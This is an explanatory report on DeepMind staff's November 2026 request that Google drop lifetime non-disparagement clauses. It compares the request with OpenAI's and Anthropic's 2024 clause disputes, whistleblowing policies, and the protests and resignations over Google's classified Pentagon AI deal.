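# Google's response to DeepMind staff over non-disparagement clauses and AI risk warnings (November 2026)

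## What Google was asked, what it answered, and the terms used

In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in Britain asked Google to delete a term from their employment contracts that forbids them to criticise the company, in some cases for the rest of their lives. They argued that the term could stop them from warning the public about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Google answered that it does not enforce the ban against people who have left, and that it had removed the part that applies after employment ends from contracts for new hires. Existing contracts, signed before the change, stayed as they were. The Washington Post published the story on 3 November, and International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) gives one of the fuller English accounts of the newspaper's findings.

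Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models, which power the company's chatbot. Google bought it in 2014. According to a former employee's essay in Transformer, which cites the lab's co-founder Demis Hassabis, the terms of the sale barred anyone from using DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Hassabis ran the lab until August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. That month, Fortune (2026) described shock in the London office, where staff learned minutes after the news about Hassabis that the long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other prominent researchers were leaving.

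DeepMind has its headquarters in London (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*), and many of its staff have British employment contracts. The Post's findings concern those contracts and do not show what Google's American staff have signed.

### Three kinds of clause

A *non-disparagement clause* is a contract term that forbids a person to criticise a company. It can cover opinions and true statements, including facts that anybody could look up. This makes it much wider than defamation law, which in England gives speakers a defence if they can prove that a damaging statement is true.

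A *confidentiality clause* forbids a person from disclosing non-public information, such as test results, source code or product plans, whether the information flatters the company or embarrasses it. Lawyers call a separate document containing this promise a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, and many people also call the clause itself an NDA.

A *noncompete clause* bars an employee from joining or starting a rival for some period after leaving. DeepMind has these too. Google has said it uses them selectively, and in some cases it pays a departing researcher for up to a year not to work for a competitor.

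A hypothetical case shows how the confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses differ. An engineer at an AI company thinks it released a model with too little testing. She sends a reporter a copy of an internal test in which the model failed a safety check one time in twenty. This breaks the confidentiality clause, and would even if the model had passed every time. It may also break the non-disparagement clause, since she means to show the company in a bad light, but the confidentiality breach already gives the company grounds to act against her.

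Suppose instead that she leaks nothing. According to the safety report the company published alongside the model, outside testers had five days with it. She writes an article that quotes the figure and calls the release reckless. The confidentiality clause doesn't apply, because every fact in her article is public, but the non-disparagement clause bars her from publishing it, though a university professor could. If she writes nothing and takes a job at a rival lab whose testing she thinks is better, only the noncompete clause restricts her.

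The contract that the Post examined set no end to the ban on criticism, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish report on the story. Under a contract like that, the engineer would be in breach whether she published her article while still in her job or twenty years after leaving it. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google removed the part of new-hire contracts that extended the ban past the end of employment, which implies that new hires still may not criticise the company while they work there.

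People can also disagree about where criticism begins. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts, spoke to the BBC despite her clause, partly because "talking about facts is not criticizing". The remark appears in an extract from the BBC's report in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). On her reading, the invented engineer could publish the five-day figure if she left out the word "reckless". A company lawyer would probably reply that choosing to publicize an unflattering figure is itself criticism. Only the exact wording of a clause, and ultimately a court, could settle the question.

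### Why "NDA" is the wrong name

The disputed DeepMind term is a non-disparagement clause, but several outlets called it an NDA. The A.V. Club did so in the headline *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* and in the article, which adds that Google has begun to remove "the NDA" from new contracts. In *‘Nice face of the devil’*, an interview with Liguori for the news site openDemocracy, Breese (2026) also writes that Google will not enforce an NDA against workers who criticise it after leaving.

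Because of the slip, someone who took the headlines literally would conclude that DeepMind's staff want permission to publish company secrets, and that Google has given this permission to new hires. The accounts of the Post's report describe no such demand or concession. If Google deleted every non-disparagement clause, the engineer who wrote the article would not be in breach of contract, but the engineer who leaked the test result still would be. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) uses the right name but still confuses the two kinds of clause, since it explains non-disparagement agreements as a way to stop workers from disclosing unfavourable information. They can have that effect, but they also forbid unfavourable opinions that disclose nothing, which no confidentiality clause covers.

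The terms are easy to confuse because a broad confidentiality clause can also work as a non-disparagement or noncompete clause. Google has had examples of both in California. The human-resources association SHRM describes how Google fired a worker at Nest, a company it owns, for posting complaints about management on Facebook. Google said the worker had broken its confidentiality rules, though the complaints look more like disparagement than a leak of secrets. Fudzilla's *Google NDA break California labour laws* (2022) reported that in January 2022 a California judge had found Google's confidentiality agreements too broad. The employee in that lawsuit had argued that he could not even describe his job to a prospective employer, so the agreement worked as a noncompete clause, which California law does not allow.

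These were American disputes under Californian law, and the British contracts may use narrower language. Still, the disputes suggest that freedom to criticise would be of limited use to DeepMind's staff. An employee who has also signed a very wide confidentiality clause may still have to ask a lawyer which of her opinions rest only on public facts.

### Why staff speech matters, and why companies restrict it

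Staff at an AI company see models still in development, test results that stay inside the company, and arguments over whether to delay a release. People outside see none of this, though they can test the models the company releases and read the reports it chooses to publish. Wilkins quotes one of the DeepMind employees who spoke to the Post making the case for speaking publicly: "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms".

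That argument needs some care because most of what only insiders know is confidential, and lifting the ban on criticism would not free them to reveal it. British whistleblowing law does protect some disclosures regardless of the contract. Staff would be free to give their judgment, which can be informative even without documents. If someone who has seen the unpublished tests calls the published report too rosy, outsiders learn that something in those tests probably deserves a question, and a journalist or member of parliament can ask it.

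Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who also resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight are insufficient for deploying AI safely in military and classified settings, according to the extract on Slashdot. He added that the company seems to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon uses its technology. Almost nobody outside Google could judge this first-hand. The quoted remarks contain no figures or documents, and they are plainly critical of Google, so they are the kind of statement a non-disparagement clause is meant to prevent.

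A ban on criticism also hurts the company's defenders. When staff may praise their employer in public but not criticize it, outsiders can't tell whether a researcher has no complaints or is keeping quiet about them, so the praise is weaker evidence.

Insiders can be wrong. Spider's Web points out that criticising an employer does not make an employee an impartial judge, and that the employee may misread a risk or lack the business context. Some critics have a grievance, or a new job at a rival. In most trades the company would answer back, and Google has no trouble getting a hearing, but a full answer may require disclosing secrets. If a former engineer writes that the testing was thin, the company might be able to refute her only by publishing the tests, and it may have sound reasons to keep them private, such as that they describe how to misuse the model. Criticism the company can't answer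 is unfair to it, but this seems a better reason to treat such criticism with caution than to forbid it, since a regulator could look at the tests in confidence and the public would at least know there was a disagreement.

Companies also have ordinary reasons for these clauses, which long predate worries about AI. The most obvious is protecting their reputation. Criticism from a former researcher hurts a company's standing with customers and recruits more than the same words from a stranger, because people assume the researcher knows the facts. That assumption also makes the criticism useful to the public. Writing about an earlier dispute at DeepMind over confidentiality clauses in harassment settlements, the columnist Parmy Olson urged the lab to drop the clauses, but accepted that letting staff talk more openly might hurt a company's reputation in the short term.

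Trust among colleagues is another reason, and perhaps a better one. A team deciding whether a model is ready needs people to object bluntly and admit their own mistakes, and they will do less of both if they expect to read about it in a newspaper. A company can fairly hold that its staff should argue inside first, and Google points to its internal channels for raising concerns. This reason is weaker once somebody has left, because a former employee no longer attends the meetings and what colleagues said in them remains confidential.

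The confidentiality clause already protects trade secrets, which companies also cite as a reason to ban criticism. Olson objected in the harassment cases that abuse at work is not a trade secret, and neither is an opinion about published facts. At most, a ban on criticism serves as a buffer, because an angry critic may let a secret slip and a company may find it easier to prove that someone criticised it than to prove where a leak came from. That is a weak reason for a restriction with no end date. Google has stopped asking new hires for a post-employment ban, which suggests that it can manage without one.

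### How much is on the public record

The evidence behind the November story is slight. According to International Business Times, the Post reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. The rest comes from Google. An executive told staff that the company does not apply the clause to people who have left (the "non-enforcement assurance"), and a spokesperson told the Post about the change to new-hire contracts.

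Liguori adds a named witness, who told the BBC that in principle she is barred from criticising Google for life. Unnamed employees also told the broadcaster that their contracts forbid public criticism. Two later pieces, Breese's interview and Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), draw largely on conversations with her and on the Post's report, so they add detail about her case but no independent evidence about anybody else's.

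Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds, according to Radar Digital. Breese says without qualification that Google employees sign the lifetime agreement, a much broader claim than one contract and one former engineer's account of her own contract can support. No published source establishes whether the clause was limited to particular jobs or years of hiring.

The retellings also differ in small ways. Wilkins cites two employees for the report that dozens of staff joined an internal discussion of the clause, while Spider's Web cites one. A photo caption in International Business Times describes former employees trying to get the restriction lifted, but the article is about current employees. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) agrees with the others on the central point, that new hires are exempt from the post-employment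 restriction and existing contracts do not change.

Google's answer leaves no serious doubt that the clause existed. Google could not remove a post-employment ban from its new contracts unless earlier ones contained it, and it would not need to reassure former staff about a term none of them had signed. It is still unclear how many people signed the clause and exactly how it was worded.

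## How OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same complaint from 2024

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced the same complaint in May 2024. It had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatening their shares if they refused. Within a week of the first press report, OpenAI said it would drop the clause from its standard exit papers and began writing to former staff to release them from it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a quieter change that summer.

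### The OpenAI exit papers

OpenAI included the ban in an agreement it gave departing employees. The main terms appear in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Signers promised not to disparage OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and accepted liability for all damages if they broke the agreement. They also promised to keep its terms secret "now and forever", so former employees who stayed silent about the company could not explain why.

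Departing OpenAI staff were under pressure to sign because they could otherwise lose their equity, meaning their stake in the company. Equity often made up most of their expected pay, and they assumed that nobody could take it back once it had "vested" under the schedule in their contract. But according to documents that Vox published on 22 May 2024, they had to sign a general release within 60 days to keep their vested units. In two cases the exit papers expired after only seven days, and a company representative refused one employee's request for another week to review them.

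One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their equity. He would still own his equity but might never be able to sell it.

Google has no such leverage over people who own its shares, because the shares trade on the stock market. But DeepMind's staff had less chance to refuse, because their non-disparagement clause is in the employment contract they signed before starting work. Someone leaving OpenAI could at least refuse to sign the exit papers and accept the consequences.

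Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement. He told his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and he told The New York Times that he was prepared to forfeit all of it, according to the NZ Herald's version of the story. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still applied.

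### From denial to release in six days

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported the lifelong ban in a Vox article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, on 17 May. Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and outsiders were wondering why so few former staff would talk about the company. After publication, a spokesperson told Piper that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not cancel it if people refused to sign. Her sources understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

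The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox published on 22 May made these apologies harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and those papers gave the company wide powers to take back vested holdings. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew about the threat, but they show that it was written company policy.

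OpenAI then said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. On 23 May it sent former employees a notice and told current staff about the change. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

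OpenAI said in the notice that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed. This assurance about money did not address whether the company had ever used the clause as a threat, which can work without being carried out.

### What the emails said

Former employees received emails with different wording, and some compared theirs under the LessWrong post. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". In another, it wrote that it was "releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". A release ends the obligation, whereas a statement of intention leaves it in place and describes the company's current plans.

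OpenAI told one commenter, apparently Beth Barnes, the head of research at the AI testing organisation METR, by email that it would release her from the two provisions in her exit agreement and did not intend to enforce similar provisions in other documents she had signed. She doubted the email's legal status because the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. She had also been advised that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, so the lack of a signed amendment may not have mattered.

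OpenAI emailed another former employee to release him from the ban on criticism, but not from his promise to keep the agreement confidential. He thought this meant he could not tell anyone that OpenAI had released him, so he wrote to the human resources department for permission and got it.

This made it hard for outsiders to check how far the release had gone. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and at the time only five had publicly reported being released. It suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Piper disagreed in the same discussion. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the notice later told her that OpenAI had released them, many others had since confirmed the same, and she had heard from nobody still waiting. She knew of almost no one who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. The only exceptions she knew of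 were people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably hear from the company, but OpenAI released them if they asked.

Piper's account is more convincing. She had sources both before and after the release date, and most people don't announce the end of a legal obligation, particularly one they have promised to keep secret. Still, her evidence comes from people willing to talk to a reporter, and someone who signed in 2018 and never followed the news might not have known there was anything to ask for.

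### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the notice, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, so Nanda was the only named signatory who worked at a leading AI company at the time. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

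The signatories argued that AI companies hold information about risks that they have only weak duties to share with governments and no duty to share with the public. Ordinary whistleblower protection would not fill the gap, in their view, because it centres on illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
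2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

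The first principle rules out both making and enforcing non-disparagement agreements. This matters for the DeepMind dispute because a company that kept the clause in its contracts but promised never to use it would meet only half of the demand. The principle covers only "risk-related" concerns, so it would not protect an engineer who criticised her employer's pay or its choice of customers.

The principle on confidential information would require much more of a company, and a company would understandably resist it. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. But employees would presumably judge for themselves whether that process had failed.

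OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A Google spokesman declined to comment, according to the copy of the New York Times story on The Lowdown Blog (2024). So Google knew of the demand more than two years before the Post's report, and one of its researchers had signed it.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

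Anthropic's clauses came to light soon afterwards. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity. The company had since decided that even this limited use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

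The foreign employment contracts are a closer parallel to DeepMind's than anything in the OpenAI case. They also suggest that such a clause can get into a contract through local legal practice, without anyone at headquarters deciding to silence staff. That would make the clause easier to excuse and to remove.

For people who had already signed, Anthropic offered less than OpenAI. McCandlish said they were free to disclose that they had signed, and that the company would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns. He expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about disclosure. One person disputed this in a reply, claiming to know of agreements that plainly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. In a follow-up, McCandlish said that everyone could now talk about having signed, whatever an earlier agreement said, and that Anthropic would continue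 to honour its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. The follow-up allowed signatories to speak about the agreements from then on, but did not settle who was right about the old wording.

Because the promise covers only safety concerns, the signer also has to work out what counts as one. A researcher who says a model helps people make weapons is clearly covered, but one who objects to a military contract, as Sofia Liguori did at DeepMind, might have to argue that this is a safety concern.

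### Whistleblowing policies up to 2026

After 2024 much of the public pressure moved to whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, who investigates, and how the company protects them from retaliation. These policies mainly govern internal reporting, so a company could have an excellent one and still forbid its staff to criticise it in a newspaper. Publishing a policy therefore does not answer the complaint about non-disparagement clauses, but it does let outsiders judge whether internal reporting is a fair substitute for speaking publicly.

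OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, the first leading AI company to do so. By January 2026, it had replaced the original three-page policy with a 13-page version. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, called the new version the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. The policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category and promises to acknowledge reports within two business days. However, AIWI found that it describes no way to appeal and does not make the promise against retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require.

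Anthropic has published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models. AIWI noted that this isn't a complete whistleblowing policy, because other misconduct falls under documents that Anthropic had not made public.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable when AIWI wrote in January 2026. *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of a safety comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had also found no public policy at DeepMind. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, credits DeepMind only with disclosing that a policy exists. It also cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

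Of these findings, only the Dutch ranking concerns the quality of Google's system, and it covers Google as a whole, not the London laboratory specifically. The others show that Google keeps its policy private. A private policy may be a good one, but outsiders can't examine the channels Google is asking them to trust. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the top three companies and gave them a B, a C and a C-minus, respectively, for governance and accountability. Those grades combine four indicators, so they are only a rough guide to how each company treats critics.

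AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders give some reason to doubt internal channels across the industry. Many did not know or understand their company's system, and some suspected they would be subtly punished for using it. AIWI also cites research showing that people who reported internally make up over 90% of retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most whistleblowers go to their employer first and would make up most cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside.

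When AIWI campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish their policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, which does not name the company.

### What a company can do about a clause people have signed

The easiest remedy is a promise not to enforce the clauses. The company can make it in a day, to everyone at once, without changing any contracts. Its value depends on who made it, in what form, and whether later managers will feel bound by it. It also does little for people who keep their word regardless of the penalty. Barnes wrote that fear of a lawsuit had never affected her decisions, but that she wanted a reputation for abiding by what she had signed, so that AI companies could trust her with confidential information.

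New terms for new staff are firmer, because their contracts omit the clause and no later manager can restore it without the employee's agreement. But these terms help the people who know least about the company. Suppose a laboratory keeps a constant size and replaces 15% of its staff each year, with everyone equally likely to leave. After four years, about half of its employees (0.85⁴, or 52%) would still be on the old contracts, and everyone who had left on those contracts would also remain bound. In November 2026 Google combined this remedy with a promise not to enforce the ban against former staff.

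A written release is the only one of these remedies that removes the obligation from people who have already accepted it. OpenAI's experience suggests that the letter should say the company releases the person, not that it intends to. It should cover every document with a non-disparagement clause, including any promise to keep the clause secret. If the contract requires both parties to sign a change, both should sign the letter. It also has to reach people who left years ago, which OpenAI's notice did not reliably do.

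Mutual agreements are harder because the company may not want to free a critic while it must stay silent itself, which is a reason to negotiate those few cases separately. In an ordinary employment contract where only the employee promises silence, a company that signs a release gives up only the power to enforce the clause, and a company that says it will never use that power should find it easy to give up.

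## How the clause came to light at DeepMind, up to October 2026

The clause became widely known in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori spoke to the BBC about a different dispute, over Google's military contracts. Before that, the lab and its staff had argued over other limits on speech and over whether Google should sell AI to armed forces.

### Earlier limits on DeepMind's staff

In 2022 a former employee called on DeepMind to stop using NDAs after harassment complaints, a dispute that Parmy Olson wrote about. In April 2025 the press reported on the lab's noncompete clauses and its tougher internal review of research papers. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

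Google had an obvious commercial motive to limit what its researchers published, because OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers published in 2017. But a paper that exposes a weakness in Gemini is also bad publicity, and a strict reviewer can hold it back without anyone mentioning a non-disparagement clause.

A researcher who submits bad news about a model for vetting at least gets an answer, even if it is no. Nobody reviews statements under the non-disparagement clause, so an employee has to decide alone whether a sentence counts as criticism, and she learns that she guessed wrong only if the company objects.

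In September 2026 a former DeepMind press officer described a ban on publicly discussing extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. This is one person's account, and press offices commonly steer staff away from awkward subjects. The ban can't always have applied to everybody, because Demis Hassabis signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing extinction risk from AI a global priority. Such a ban would also differ from the contract clause, which restricts criticism of Google on any topic, because it would cover statements about extinction risk even if they didn't criticize Google.

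### Military work before 2026

In 2018 Google worked with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter in protest, and several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, but under pressure from staff they decided not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026) adds in Fortune that the episode left the company wary of defence work in general.

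The terms of DeepMind's 2014 sale banned military uses, and the lab itself pledged in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the essay in Transformer.

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government worth about a billion dollars. Through it, Google's cloud business supplies AI tools to Israel's military and to leading Israeli weapons makers, according to Biddle. As DeepMind worked more closely with the rest of Google, its own promises became a weaker guarantee of where its models would end up.

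Some of the lab's staff objected in a 2024 letter, asking Google to review how military clients were using DeepMind's technology and to set up a new governance body. The letter didn't name a particular war, but it linked to reports alleging that the Israeli military used AI for surveillance and targeting. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

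### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

By spring 2026 Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had made AI a priority for the armed forces. Companies that hesitated had seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused the military's conditions for a contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*.

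On 27 April, Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military AI work. They wrote that they knew from working on AI that these systems could centralise power and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). More than 600 people from DeepMind, the cloud division and elsewhere signed, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google's parent company employs well over 150,000 people, so the signatories were less than 0.5% of the workforce, but they included people who build the models and people with a lot to lose.

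The signatories wanted Google to reject all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also asked Google to disclose its current Defense Department contracts and to create a standing ethics board that included employees to judge future military deals, according to Quartz (2026).

They object to classified work because Google can't monitor how its models are used there. When a model runs on Google's own servers, the company can see what customers ask and cut off anyone who abuses it. But the military keeps its classified networks "air-gapped", or physically cut off from the outside, so Google can't see the questions, the answers or the decisions based on them. The Next Web concludes that any red line Google negotiated would depend entirely on the Pentagon's assurances.

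Google signed before the end of the month. On 1 May the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The others were OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection.

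王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's later report, gives the main terms of Google's contract. The Pentagon may use the models for any lawful government purpose. It may not use them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Read literally, the second term rules out autonomous weapons only where oversight is inadequate, and on an air-gapped network Google is poorly placed to know whether it is.

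There is a reasonable case for signing anyway. Elected governments answer for how their armies fight, and few people would want a software supplier to be able to veto national defence decisions. Most suppliers to the military never learn what happens to their products. Google, however, has promised in its published AI principles to maintain human oversight and respect international law and human rights. Its staff were asking how it could keep those promises for systems it cannot observe. Trusting the customer is one answer, but it is a much weaker commitment than the one Google published.

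Liguori, one of the signatories, told Bloomberg in April that management had mostly responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts, "but it's all left very broad". She was still an employee and spoke under her own name. If her contract restricted criticism during employment as well as afterwards, she was already close to breaching it six months before she resigned.

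She stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. René Mayrhofer, a Google director outside DeepMind, resigned over the agreement. According to People Matters, he described himself as a pacifist who had long ago decided not to contribute to offensive military work.

The 2018 tactics of a letter and resignations did not work this time. In 2018 Google had one contract to give up, and the Pentagon had not yet shown what it might do to a company that refused its terms. In 2026 seven other companies had also signed, so staff could no longer argue that Google would keep AI off the classified networks by refusing.

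### The union vote in May

A campaign for union recognition was also under way at DeepMind. In May, 98% of the union members who voted backed it. The vote did not measure support among staff who had not joined the union or did not vote. For example, if a fifth of the workforce belonged to the union and half of those members voted, 98% support would be about a tenth of all staff.

Recognition gives a British union the right to negotiate with the employer over at least pay, hours and holidays. The employer can agree to bargain over more, including contract terms such as a ban on criticism. Even if Google refused to discuss such a ban, a union would be useful to the staff bound by it, because officials employed by the union haven't signed DeepMind's contracts and can criticise the company in public. They would still need members to tell them what was wrong, and the confidentiality clause would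 limit what those members could pass on.

### Alex Turner's account

Alex Turner, the researcher who wrote the essay in Transformer, gave the fullest description of the fight inside Google. On 15 July he published a much longer version, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, on his own website. It names the executives he lobbied and describes his meetings with them.

He had tried to give Google an alternative to signing whatever the Pentagon offered. In his own time, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. It stayed with them until Google signed, according to his summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Why I left Google DeepMind*. Senior managers had meanwhile insisted that Google would not sign.

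Turner also lobbied Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of killer robots. Dean agreed to sign an *amicus brief*, a submission by outsiders to a court, backing Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner then asked Dean to use his influence against Google's own deal, but does not think Dean did.

This is one side of the story. Dean may have argued against the deal in meetings Turner never heard about, and the chief executive did not simply ignore the proposal but sent it to the policy department. In an appendix, Turner considers the objection that the Pentagon would have refused his terms even if Google had adopted them. The treatment of Anthropic makes that seem likely, though a refusal would at least have shown that Google had asked for them.

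Turner had lunch with the chief scientist and wrote directly to the head of the lab, but no internal process obliged anyone to assess his proposal and reply. A hotline for reporting misconduct would not have helped much, because he was objecting to a lawful decision by the people in charge.

Turner could publish all this without an obvious legal problem, but that doesn't mean colleagues in London could do the same. The clause reported in November is in British contracts, and a photograph with the essay shows Turner outside a Google office in San Francisco.

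### August and September

Three weeks after Turner's essay appeared, Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day. He told staff that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, felt close, and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Dean's departure became known at the same time, so staff who objected to the Pentagon work lost the two senior people Turner had thought most worth persuading.

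That month Google also moved its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that critics feared the team would lose access to the lab's work, some of its independence and some of its ability to detect threats. These fears are plausible, because people who sit with the engineers hear about problems early, and a department that deals with governments has reasons to avoid embarrassing news. But a team could also be freer to judge a model if it doesn't answer to the people who built it. The effect of the move would depend on what the team could still see and whether it could stop a release.

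The change also affected the argument about speech, because concerned employees have more reason to want to speak outside the company if they doubt that its specialists have enough access or influence.

In September two more researchers left and gave a different reason. Bilal Chughtai warned that AI progress might be moving faster than research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (2026), Josh Engels said that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years. CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) notes that public alarm was already growing after a warning from the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon a week earlier.

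A non-disparagement clause affects those departures differently from the military resignations. A researcher can say that AI may kill everyone without mentioning Google, since the warning applies to every company in the field. On an ordinary reading, the clause is a greater threat to someone who says that Google signed a bad contract and can't supervise its own product, because that person is criticizing Google directly, even though the claim is less frightening.

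### The October resignations

Andreas Kirsch, who left early in October, criticised Google's oversight of military work and told the BBC that the company's governance was not good enough to develop artificial superintelligence safely. In the extract on Slashdot, he also said that Google seemed to have "no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's use of its AI. This fits the published terms and what is known about air-gapped networks, though the word "seemed" suggests that even an insider had not been told exactly what Google had agreed to.

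Liguori, an Italian living in London, resigned in the week of 19 October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023, seeing it as a dream company where she could work close to scientists. She developed AI to route power more efficiently through the electrical grid. This work was far removed from weapons, but she came to feel that this made things worse. She told Ette Media that projects like hers served as "ethics washing", making the company look kind while it sold AI to armies.

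Project Nimbus first made her question her place there. She was watching the war in Gaza as a new mother, and kept thinking that her company was complicit. According to her, Google staff and an outside consultancy had warned the company before it signed the contract that the deal could facilitate human rights violations. The advice was to withhold AI tools and write Google's AI principles into the contract. She joined employee protests and tried to talk to executives, but came away disillusioned. The Pentagon agreement then convinced her that Google was giving up both restrictions on its technology and any power to monitor it.

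Her objections in her resignation letter, which she sent to colleagues and published, went beyond military work. She no longer believed DeepMind's technology would do society more good than harm, and she called the race to deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) a terrible idea "in *this* society and historical moment". She could imagine a world where AI helped cut waste and protect ecosystems, but she did not think the present world was like that.

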